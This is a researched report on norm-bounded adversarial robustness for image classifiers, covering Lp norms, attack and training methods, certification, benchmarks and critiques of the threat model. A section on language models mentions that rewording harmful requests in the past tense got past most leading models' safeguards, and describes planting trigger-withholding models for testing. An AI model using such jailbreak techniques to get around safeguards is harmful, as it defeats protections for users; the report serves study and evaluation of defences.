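# Value Choices in Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness

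## What a norm-bounded threat model specifies

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. In much of it, an attacker may change each picture by no more than a fixed distance, and the model's score is the share of pictures it still labels correctly. The distance is usually measured with one of a family of formulas called Lp norms, hence the name norm-bounded robustness.

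Researchers disagree about what the score means. Some treat the rule as a neutral test, others object that no real attacker is bound by it, and others argue that choosing the distance is a value judgment about which changes to a picture should not matter. To follow the dispute, readers need to know what the rule fixes and what someone has to choose.

### Small changes that flip an answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a picture that a neural network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label. Finding the exact minimum is too hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. The method made AlexNet, a network for recognising objects in photographs, label randomly chosen pictures "ostrich". The average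 distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Random noise did far less harm than changes computed for the particular network under attack. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 51% of the images still got the right label after noise had made them hard for people to read. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. The direction of a change evidently matters much more than its size, so robustness research studies the worst change available instead of a typical one.

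These results count as errors only if the perturbation leaves the object's true category unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues assumed this when they wrote that a small perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image". Few people would dispute the assumption for a distortion of 0.0065, but it needs more evidence as the permitted change grows.

The term has since acquired a broad and a narrow sense. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use the broad sense, which covers any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Much of the literature uses the narrow sense, which covers only slightly changed copies of inputs that the model handled correctly.

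A robustness test needs a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with no limits could corrupt the network's stored weights, or paint a different object into the picture. The paper follows a principle from cryptography in assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence (a "white-box" attacker). The usual limit on what the attacker may do is a cap on the size of the change to the input.

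### Four ways to measure a change

A greyscale picture is a list of numbers, one per pixel, and a change is another list of the same length that the attacker adds to it. Capping the size of a change requires a rule that turns this list into a single number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general form: take the absolute value of each entry, raise it to the power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the plain sum of the changes, and with p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows the largest entry dominates, and L-infinity is simply that entry. L0 counts the entries that differ from zero. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling a change leaves the count as it was.)

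Suppose an image has four pixels, all mid-grey at 0.5. One attacker raises only one pixel by 0.4, and another raises all four by 0.1.

| Norm | What it measures | Change (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | Change (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed pixels | 1 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the changes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squares | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.1 |

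The bright dot and the even brightening are the same size under L1. The dot is twice as large under L2 and four times as large under L-infinity, but under L0 the brightening is four times as large as the dot. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 therefore permits the brightening and forbids the dot, and an L0 limit of one pixel does the opposite. Which change counts as smaller depends on the norm, and the pixel values don't determine which norm to use.

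These differences grow with image size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by all 255 brightness steps, ten pixels by 80 steps each, or a thousand pixels by 8 each. In colour images, even counting changed pixels under L0 involves a decision, because each pixel has three values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of the three differs, reasoning that allowing changes to one colour but not another is not a meaningful restriction.

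The norm ball is the set of all inputs within a chosen radius, ε (epsilon), of a starting input. This report gives radii on the 0 to 1 pixel scale, so 8/255, a common choice for L-infinity, lets every pixel change by up to eight brightness steps.

### The objective, read in words

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula, which later work has largely kept:

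min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where S = { δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

In the min-max objective, x is a picture with label y, and S is the set of allowed changes, here every change δ whose norm is at most ε. The loss L grows as the network's answer moves away from y. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change can produce, and E is the average of that worst loss over pictures and labels from the data. The outer minimum is taken over the network's parameters θ, to make this average as low as possible. The norm and the radius ε enter only through S. Mądry and colleagues wrote that for images they choose S so that it "captures perceptual similarity", and they described fuller notions of similarity as a matter for future research.

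For testing, researchers usually replace the loss with whether the model's prediction is right or wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly whatever allowed change the attacker makes. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, so their public leaderboard reports an approximation. It runs AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and counts the images that the model still classifies correctly under all of them. A stronger attack might cause more errors, so the published figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

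A robust accuracy figure is incomplete without the norm, the radius and the attacker's level of access. The sample claim in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) is 90% accuracy under the L-infinity norm at a radius of 0.031, against an attacker with full access to the network. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends a curve that shows accuracy at every radius, which removes the need to fix one in advance. Each curve still covers only one norm, and a reader judging whether a model is safe enough has to decide which radii matter.

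### Attack, training and proof

Nobody can check every picture in a norm ball, so attackers search it. The standard method, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point in the ball and computes the gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. Under L-infinity, the attacker shifts every pixel one small step in that direction, moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it, and repeats. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255 during training.

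Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small steps succeed because they add up. Each picture in CIFAR-10, the usual test set of small colour photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. If a model multiplies each number by a weight and sums the results, moving every number by 8/255 in the harmful direction shifts the total by about 96 times the average size of a weight, though no number moves by more than about 3% of its range. Real networks are not linear, and the search could miss the worst point. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but did not rule out isolated worse points.

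In adversarial training, the developer attacks each batch of training pictures, keeps the original labels, and updates the network on the attacked copies. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with a one-step attack, weighting the losses on clean and attacked pictures equally. They wrote that this first guess at the weight worked well enough that they saw no need to explore others. The network's error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. With a multi-step attack, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in 2017, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% against AutoAttack in 2024, training on 300 million synthetic pictures.

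Certification proves that a model's answer stays the same everywhere in the ball, rather than searching for a change that alters it. Cohen and colleagues distinguish exact methods, which determine whether a harmful change exists but do not scale to large networks, from conservative ones, which either prove that none exists or reach no conclusion. Their own conservative method, randomized smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to the picture many times and returns the label that the network gives most often. If the winning label has probability p and the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of σ times Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, that distance is about 0.64. In practice, the method estimates p by sampling, so the guarantee holds with very high probability, not certainty. On ImageNet, a set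 of photographs in 1,000 classes, it certified 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that, if one knows only the probabilities of the labels under Gaussian noise, the region one can certify is exactly an L2 ball. Here the norm does follow from a proof, but the proof relies on the shape of Gaussian noise and not on any fact about human vision.

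### What the formula leaves to a person

The formula does not determine the starting input, the norm, the radius, the source of the correct label or the weight of each error. Someone has to choose these before the rest can be calculated.

In the usual setup, the attacker must start from a random test image. Gilmer and colleagues describe other setups, in which the attacker may submit anything that looks real, or anything that carries the required content. For example, a spammer who must get one particular message past a filter has fewer options than a spammer who will settle for any message that gets through.

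Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm is best. They write that no distance metric perfectly measures similarity as humans judge it, and they use L0, L2 and L-infinity because earlier work did. Carlini and colleagues add that the best choice depends on the task. L0 may suit binary features better than L-infinity, and for malware the size of the change may not matter as long as the program still does its damage. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, classes both norm and radius as "part of the modeling assumption".

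RobustBench takes its radii from earlier literature, on the ground that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. The human choice is easier to see in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), where six US election security experts looked at physical examples of the attacks and decided by majority vote which levels counted as imperceptible: 16/255 for L-infinity, 2 for L2, and 20 for L1. Another panel might have voted differently, and the radius has a large effect on the score. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one training method on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of about 47% at 8/255 and about 11% at 32/255.

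The label is easy to overlook because nobody relabels the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues write that adversarial training replaces the human labeler with "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points." Learning theorists distinguish two standards: constant-in-the-ball robustness requires the original label everywhere in the ball, and exact-in-the-ball robustness requires the true label of each changed input. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), which studies sets of near-equally good models, uses the constant version because the true labels of the changed inputs are unknown. A certificate likewise proves only that the model's answer stays the same within the ball, so the answer may still be wrong.

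Robust accuracy gives every error the same weight. Mistaking a cat for a dog lowers the score as much as mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Carlini and colleagues note that someone defending against malware may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless. Gilmer and colleagues point to earlier security research that weighted each error separately, but they leave out those weights for simplicity. Training can involve a similar weighting. Bartoldson and colleagues use a loss that balances accuracy on clean images against accuracy on attacked ones, and they set the balance with a parameter of 5. Someone who cared more about clean images would choose a lower number.

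Whether the norm-bounded test is neutral depends on which of these five decisions follow from mathematics, which from facts about people or attackers, and which from habit or preference.

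## The case for norm balls as a neutral test

Researchers who defend the norm ball seldom claim that real attackers stay within it. Carlini and colleagues, who include several inventors of the standard attacks and defences, call the threat model "highly limited" but still recommend working on it. They and other defenders give five reasons. The ball supplies labels for images that nobody has labelled, lets critics refute claims, permits proofs, sets a minimum that any robust model should meet, and gives basic science a simple problem to study. These reasons are largely independent, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

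### Labels for pictures that nobody labelled

To score a model on a picture, a tester has to know the correct label. An attacker produces new pictures for each model, so nobody can label them in advance. Testers who use a norm ball avoid this problem by assuming that every picture within the radius has the same label as the original. Gilmer and colleagues call this "label propagation" and trace it to the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, which used the error rate inside a norm ball to express the idea that a small enough change should never alter the class.

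A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values. At a radius of 8/255, the attacker can choose among up to 17 of those values for each number, so one human label covers up to 17 to the power 3,072 pictures, a figure with 3,780 digits.

By the same arithmetic, the ball contains only about one in 10^3,618 of all possible pictures of that size. Gilmer and colleagues note that the method scores a model on only a small fraction of possible inputs, and that nobody has an easy automatic way to score it on the rest. A copy of the picture shifted sideways may deserve the same label and still lie far outside the ball. The method also assumes that the original picture's label is still right for the changed pictures, which depends on how people see them.

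### Claims that others can refute

According to Carlini and colleagues, both developers and critics must keep to a stated threat model. If developers claim robustness to L2 changes of at most 1.5, a critic must break the defence with an L2 change below 1.5 to refute the claim. Breaking it with an L-infinity change below 0.1 would not do so, but it would be worth publishing because it might show that the defence has little practical use.

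Critics have often used those terms. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 defences that Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had shown to be weaker than reported. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have bypassed more than 50 defences from leading machine-learning venues. Critics often needed only attack methods that already existed when the defence came out.

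Many of these defences had hidden the gradient without removing the errors. For example, a developer might add a processing step that gives the attacker no usable gradient. The usual search then stalls and the model looks robust, even though the ball still contains images it misclassifies. An attacker who knows about the step can make the search work again by replacing the step with a smooth approximation, or by querying the model many times to estimate the gradient.

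Attacks tailored to one defence are called adaptive. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) sets out a procedure for building them, in which the attacker reads the defence paper for possible weak points, forms and tests hypotheses, and only then builds the final attack. The paper states that the choice of which defences to present did not depend on how the attacks turned out. It also cautions that although a break shows the original evaluation was inadequate, the underlying technique may still have some merit, which its developers would have to demonstrate against a strong adaptive attack.

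A radius also lets researchers check the test itself. Carlini and colleagues expect attacks to succeed more often as the radius grows, and a very large radius to reduce the model to guessing. At an L-infinity radius of 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture into a uniform mid-grey square, so if a model still seems to score well, the attack is faulty. Gilmer and colleagues describe a related warning sign, "hardness inversion", in which a model scores higher against a strictly stronger attacker.

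### RobustBench, AutoAttack and the current scores

Tailored attacks take skilled labour, and the maintainers of RobustBench write on its website that such evaluations are very time-consuming and cannot be standardised. They instead chose a fixed test, AutoAttack, and restricted the kinds of model they accept. According to Schwinn and colleagues, such leaderboards exclude defences that rely on randomness or on components without a usable gradient, because those are the hardest to evaluate.

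According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026), Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, which they designed, against 49 published defences and, in all but one case, measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight. On the RobustBench leaderboard of late 2020, four published defences had robust accuracy below 2% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, although they classified between 89% and 94% of unaltered pictures correctly. An undefended network scored 0.00%.

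A fixed test encourages developers to tune their models to it. Croce and colleagues therefore ask outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's output suggests that a score is too high.

In late 2020 the best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test was 65.87%. On the leaderboard used in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), the best model, by Amini and colleagues, had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly. That is a gain of about nine points in under six years, and the newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024.

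| Test | Models | Mean accuracy on unaltered pictures | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The rows contain different models, so comparing them does not show which test is harder, though Bunzel considers the L2 test the weaker threat on CIFAR-10.

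The standard test is less reproducible in practice than in theory. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, ran 102 attacks on nine networks and scored each attack by how close it came to the best result any of them found. On CIFAR-10, one attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts. A tester using the weaker version would have reported a more robust model. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, a different set of attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack under L2 on 12 of 13 models, using 4,000 passes through the model where AutoAttack used up to 7,566. These results cast doubt on particular scores but do little to weaken the argument for an explicit rule, because researchers could find the errors only by searching the same ball.

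### Room for proofs

Proving that no allowed change alters a model's answer requires an exact description of the allowed changes. A norm and a radius provide one, whereas "looks the same to a person" is too imprecise for a proof. Schwinn and colleagues credit clear threat models and fairly small networks for the growth of certification methods.

Attacks then give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. If an attack fools a model on 40 of 100 test pictures and a certificate covers 35 of the others, the model's robust accuracy on the 100 pictures is between 35% and 60%, whatever anyone later discovers about the remaining 25.

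Khan and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a small enough change to a picture cannot change their classifier's answer. The first part of the classifier turns the picture into a shorter list of numbers, and the second compares that list with typical examples of each class. Suppose the first part increases the distance between a picture and its neighbours by at most a factor of L, and the second gives the same answer whenever the list moves by less than ε. A change of size d in the picture then moves the list by at most L times d, so the answer cannot change as long as d is below ε/L. With L = 4 and ε = 2, the answer cannot change for any d below 0.5. Each step of the proof depends on a measure of distance. In their experiments, Khan and colleagues controlled L only by sampling points near the training pictures, so they describe the robustness they report as empirical and not certified.

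Carlini and colleagues prefer provable methods where they are available, but they point out that a proof covers only the images that were checked, not new ones the system receives. They also judged in 2019 that the best unproven defences often had an estimated robustness orders of magnitude greater than anything provable.

The argument does not single out Lp norms either, because proofs require some precise distance, not a particular one. Khan and colleagues cite work by Voráček and Hein, who certified 40.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures under LPIPS, a distance its designers fitted to human judgments of similarity.

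### A minimal check

Carlini and colleagues concede that a model that resists norm-bounded changes may still fail against realistic attackers, but they add that a model that fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. If a freer attacker can make every change in the norm ball and others besides, the worst change available to that attacker is at least as bad as the worst one in the ball. AutoAttack fools the best CIFAR-10 model on about a quarter of the test pictures at 8/255, so a freer attacker with the same access can fool it on at least that many.

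The inference depends on the freer attacker being able to make those small changes. A person who can only hold a printed sign in front of a camera cannot set each pixel to a chosen value. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often assume the attacker directly controls the model's inputs, and that in malware detection or language those inputs may be hard for the attacker to work out. "Almost certainly" is therefore fair when the attacker uploads image files but generous when a camera captures the images.

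Khan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the strength of the attack. They write that a model which fails against the one-step attack from 2014 cannot count as robust in any meaningful sense, because that attack is about the weakest a tester would use.

Worst-case testing is useful even when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who tries a million random conditions has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. A deliberate search for the worst condition could find one, and if a strong search finds nothing, that is good evidence that chance alone won't cause a failure either. This evidence applies only to the set of conditions the tester searched.

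Researchers also dispute why errors so close to ordinary pictures deserve special attention. The main text of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues suggests that a model becomes easier to attack as errors fill a larger volume of the space of possible inputs. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in a separate subsection. He noted that the pictures the one-step attack can produce take up no volume, yet for most undefended models they very probably include an error. Attackers care whether they can find an error easily, repeat it, and use it against several models. On that view, a small region around real pictures is a sensible place to start checking, although the argument does not settle how large the region should be.

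### Basic research on a toy problem

Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the norm ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and that they hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. Four years after the original paper, Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, concluded that the solutions had not yet carried over.

In a footnote to the same critique, Goodfellow still defends work on small-norm perturbations as useful basic research when it reveals fundamental techniques, shortcomings or advances in deep networks. He adds that such work may later have implications for security. The critique addresses work that cites security as its motive, and it explicitly excludes studies of perturbations that aim to improve generalisation or imitate biology.

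Carlini and colleagues treat robustness as a measure of progress separate from performance. On many widely studied tasks, machines have almost caught up with people in ordinary accuracy. Under attack the gap is enormous, because changes that would trouble a person very little can reduce a model to guessing. They take this to suggest a fundamental difference in how people and machines make decisions, though they note in a footnote that people who see a picture only briefly also appear vulnerable to some adversarial examples.

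RobustBench's website gives further reasons for studying Lp robustness, including interpretability, transfer learning (reusing a trained network for a new task) and more stable training of image generators. None of these requires an attacker. But if these reasons justify the use of norm balls, a good score does not support any claim about safety. Carlini and colleagues argue that a study's motive should determine its evaluation, so a paper that justifies its threat model as basic science cannot then present its results as protection for a deployed system.

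### What language-model research lacks

Schwinn and colleagues make the case for norm balls by looking at attacks on language models, which have no equivalent. An attacker can usually write any text, so there is no agreed distance to limit. Success is also harder to test, because a tester has to decide whether a reply is harmful, whereas an image classifier's answer can be checked against a label. Early studies searched replies for set phrases, and others asked people to judge them. Later ones mostly used another language model as judge, and Schwinn and colleagues cite evidence that such judges are often only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

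Several of the benefits above disappear as a result. Some benchmarks count copying copyrighted text as a failure of robustness, although some developers never trained their models to refuse it, so the score mixes a model's resistance to attack with its developer's policy. The check with an unlimited attacker fails too. Schwinn and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even unconstrained attacks could not break these models without considerable manual effort, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the defence works.

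One proposal for making results measurable again is to study smaller problems. A researcher could test only whether a model obeys explicit instructions to use slurs, because finding a slur in a text is much easier than judging harm in general. Or a developer could train a model to withhold a key unless the user supplies a hidden trigger, so that everyone knows a successful attack exists and can tell when someone has found it. The proposal also includes open models, public leaderboards and fixed versions of commercial systems. It is meant to complement research on realistic threats.

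The same paper contains the main objection to its proposal, which is that simple tests may produce a false sense of security. For example, image models that resist norm-bounded attacks can still fail under changes of colour or weather. Schwinn and colleagues also give an example from language models, where rewording a harmful request in the past tense got past the safeguards of most leading models. People found this weakness after automatic attacks had missed it.

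### Neutral between researchers

The slur test would apply equally to every laboratory, since researchers with different politics can usually agree on whether a word appears in a reply. But someone had to choose slurs to stand for harm, and another person might have chosen medical misinformation. "Neutral" can therefore mean two things. A test is neutral between researchers if the same rule applies to all of them and anyone can check the result. It is free of value judgments only if the rule doesn't depend on anyone's view of which changes or errors matter. The five arguments for norm balls mainly establish neutrality between researchers.

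At an L-infinity radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square. That square lies in the ball around every image, so the rule requires a model to give it all ten CIFAR-10 labels, when a model can give it only one. Since the CIFAR-10 test set has equal numbers in each class, no model can exceed a robust accuracy of 10%. This rule is explicit, its scores are reproducible, and the 10% limit is provable. Researchers still reject it because a grey square is no longer a picture of a cat, which relies on a view about what people should be able to recognise. That view doesn't follow from reproducibility or provability, and the label-passing argument assumes it from the start.

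The minimal check, at a tiny radius, comes closer to being free of value judgments because people with very different priorities can agree that a model should not change its answer there. That agreement justifies the test.

Choosing a model based on these scores also requires judgment. The critique by Gilmer and colleagues reproduces a plot that compares an undefended model with one trained to resist L-infinity attacks. The undefended model is more accurate on ordinary pictures, and the trained one is more accurate under attack. The trained model has the higher overall accuracy only if attackers who follow the stated rule are present at least 7.1% of the time. This threshold applies if all errors are equally bad. If an error under attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold would fall to about 0.8%. Two companies that expect attackers 3% of the time could therefore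 accept every accuracy figure in the plot and reasonably deploy different models because they weigh the errors differently.

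## The case that the rules describe no real attacker

The 7.1% threshold applies only to attackers who follow the stated rule, so a developer who relies on it needs some reason to think such attackers exist. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for systems whose attackers would have to keep their changes too small for people to notice. They found none and concluded that most papers on defences study a game with no link to any specific security concern.

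Gilmer and colleagues use the term "standard rules" for the usual setup, in which the attacker makes a bounded change to a random test picture. They count well over fifty recent papers that followed these rules, often without stating them. Researchers who design attacks have largely kept to the standard rules. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues describe the norm ball as a "self-imposed" budget and note that Lp norms have become increasingly controversial, but they study L0, L2 and L-infinity because existing attacks have converged on those three.

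Outside research, people limit themselves when they would lose something by going further. Gilmer and colleagues therefore consider different kinds of attacker in turn and ask what each would lose by making a larger change.

### Five kinds of attacker

Their classification covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and timing. An attacker may need one particular wrong answer or accept any error, and may know everything about the model or only be able to send it a few inputs. Timing matters because a defender who sees the attack first can train on examples of it, whereas the standard rules generally require a model to withstand attacks that nobody has designed yet.

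Most of the critique rests on a fourth item, the action space, which is the set of inputs that the attacker may submit.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A picture the attacker did not choose, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A picture the attacker did not choose, with any change that keeps its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
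| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A banned visitor in disguise passes a face-recognition camera without alarming the guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | A spammer sends an advertisement as an image |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The pirate's viewers want a free boxing match and will put up with a cropped picture or a film of someone's television to get it. Pirates were already using such tricks in 2018. The spammer builds the image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. The guards have never seen the visitor's undisguised face, so they cannot tell how far the disguise departs from it. The thief may have no audience, but still needs a physical object to hold up to the camera.

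Subtlety can still help an attacker by making an attack easier to deny and perhaps delaying its discovery. Gilmer and colleagues accept both points but treat subtlety as a preference rather than a requirement. An attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different picture, but the standard rules forbid both.

They call their scenarios sketches, do not claim to know all the relevant facts about each system, and accept that a realistic case for the standard rules may still emerge. Their conclusion rests on having searched for such a case and found none, so one good counterexample would weaken it.

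### Why an attacker would knock over the stop sign

The most common motivating story in papers on defences is that someone makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it and crashes. But this attacker would choose the sign, or at least the intersection, whereas under the standard rules the attacker is given a random picture. The attacker also wouldn't need to keep the changes small, because they could use stickers, scratches or other defacement. A widely cited experiment by Evtimov and colleagues used signs with plainly visible alterations, which fit the standard rules only if one measures the size of a change by the number of pixels altered and allows many of them.

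Gilmer and colleagues then ask whether someone with this goal would bother with machine learning. Subtly altering the sign takes expertise and effort, and may not work on the model in the car. Knocking it over, as people and the wind already do, takes no expertise, works in any light and from any angle, and leaves the model with no sign to read.

Designers of self-driving cars have to cope with signs that have fallen, signs that were never installed, and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them. A car that handles those situations safely has much of the protection it needs against altered signs. Making its classifier resist invisible changes might make the car more dangerous if the classifier then reads ordinary signs less accurately.

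One defense of studying small perturbations is that a subtle alteration to a road sign might last for months, while a road crew will replace a fallen sign within days. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, answers that nobody can check every input, especially where a model runs at scale, and that an attacker can wait until no one is looking. There would be little point in automating face verification if a person had to check every face. His answer is stronger for online systems than for a street corner that hundreds of people pass each day, where an attacker does gain from being discreet. But a sticker that passes for graffiti would be discreet enough, and it would lie far outside any norm ball in common use.

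Malware has real, well-funded attackers, but it fits the standard rules no better. Two of the defence papers limit the attacker to changing a few entries in the list of features that the defender extracts from a program. A malware author has no reason to start from a randomly chosen malicious program or to count how many entries change. Malware authors already rewrite and encrypt their code to get past detectors.

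In other cases a human check makes a subtle attack pointless. If a driver alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, the photograph may just go to a human reviewer, so the driver would do better to make the plate unreadable to everyone. A cheque forger has to get past the bank teller who later compares the image with the payment. Someone trying to pass a guarded checkpoint as another person would prefer a disguise that fools both the guard and the camera.

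An invisible change is therefore useful to an attacker only when someone looks at the input but doesn't check the model's answer. If nobody looked at the input, the attacker could alter it freely, and checking the answer would expose the attack. The stop sign comes close to meeting both conditions, since passers-by see the sign but not how the car classifies it. The example still fails because the attacker has an easier way to cause the same harm.

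### The test set attack

Every norm ball allows a change of zero, so an attacker can follow the standard rules without altering anything. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. The attacker submits an ordinary picture and hopes that the model gets it wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable because it made some errors on unaltered pictures. Many of the defences made more of these errors than the undefended model, so they were weaker against this attacker.

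The 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's 2026 comparison mislabel on average 12.5% of unaltered pictures, so an attacker who submits random test pictures needs about eight tries to cause an error. The same attacker would need about 20 tries against an undefended model that is right 95% of the time. The best model in the comparison mislabels 6.4%, which raises the number of tries to about 16, so recent defences have recovered much of the loss.

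People do attack models this way. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that Twitter users had posted after fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that judges whether a picture contains a hot dog. Some were ordinary photographs, including one of a granola bar and one of a traffic cone. Others were lightly staged, such as one of a dachshund in a hot dog costume. None of these pictures required knowledge of the app's network.

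Goodfellow also disagrees with his co-authors about this attack. He argues that attackers want errors they can find easily and repeat, and that a benchmark's test set doesn't necessarily resemble the conditions in which a model will be used. The frequency of errors on such a set matters most when nobody is attacking. He therefore thinks developers should estimate the real conditions, because it is too optimistic to assume that attackers never appear and too pessimistic to assume that they always do.

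The plot behind the 7.1% threshold applies this approach and includes a third model, trained against a multi-step attack. That model is more accurate on ordinary pictures than the other defended model, and more accurate under attack than the undefended one. But at every frequency of attack, one of those two models does better overall.

The two sides agree that a higher error rate helps an attacker who submits unaltered pictures, but they disagree about how much such attackers matter. Repeatability alone doesn't settle the disagreement, since an attacker who finds one misclassified photograph can send it again. Goodfellow's argument is stronger when the attacker needs a particular wrong answer for a particular picture, because chance errors will seldom produce it. For an attacker who will accept any error, few attacks are easier than the test set attack.

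### Changing only the background

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a leading defence, Mądry's model for MNIST digits, outside its own rules. Its developers had trained it to withstand any change of up to 0.3 per pixel, and other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it within that limit.

The test represented a realistic abuse in which someone tries to get embarrassing pictures of another person past a social media filter. The pictures must still clearly show the victim, but they can otherwise differ from the originals in any way. For digits, the equivalent requirement is that a person can still read the number.

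The first attack left the digit alone and altered the background pixels without limit. A pixel was treated as part of the digit if it was within two steps, across or down, of a pixel brighter than 0.7. The model's accuracy fell to 0%. The second attack drew a line across the picture at a random angle and used no information about the model's weights, design or training data. It caused an error within six queries half the time.

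A larger radius would not help. The background changes were so large under every Lp norm that any ball containing them would also contain pictures of other digits. A model would then have to give wrong answers to satisfy the rule, as it does for the grey square at a radius of 0.5. Gilmer and colleagues infer that further progress under the standard rules is unlikely to protect against this attack.

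The defence's developers had claimed robustness only to changes of at most 0.3, and the experiment did not refute that claim. It is also unsurprising that a model fails against changes it never met in training. The background rule was specific to MNIST, where bright strokes lie on a dark field, although an attacker could mark out the background of a photograph by hand. Still, the experiment shows that a high score inside the ball is no assurance that a filter will work when its users can alter pictures as they like.

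The damage the random lines could do depends on the rest of the system. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of six queries would imply about an 11% chance per attempt. A site that banned people after one failed upload would then stop roughly nine in ten attackers. Gilmer and colleagues mention such bans, along with users who report offensive posts, and accept that a site with those protections might manage with a weak classifier.

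### What attackers have done

The 2018 critique reasons mostly from plausible scenarios. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) instead examined records of actual attacks. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no incident they could trace to adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

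A security company then gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to catch web pages that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, and human experts had to sort them. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. When Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest, they found simple tricks that attackers had known for decades.

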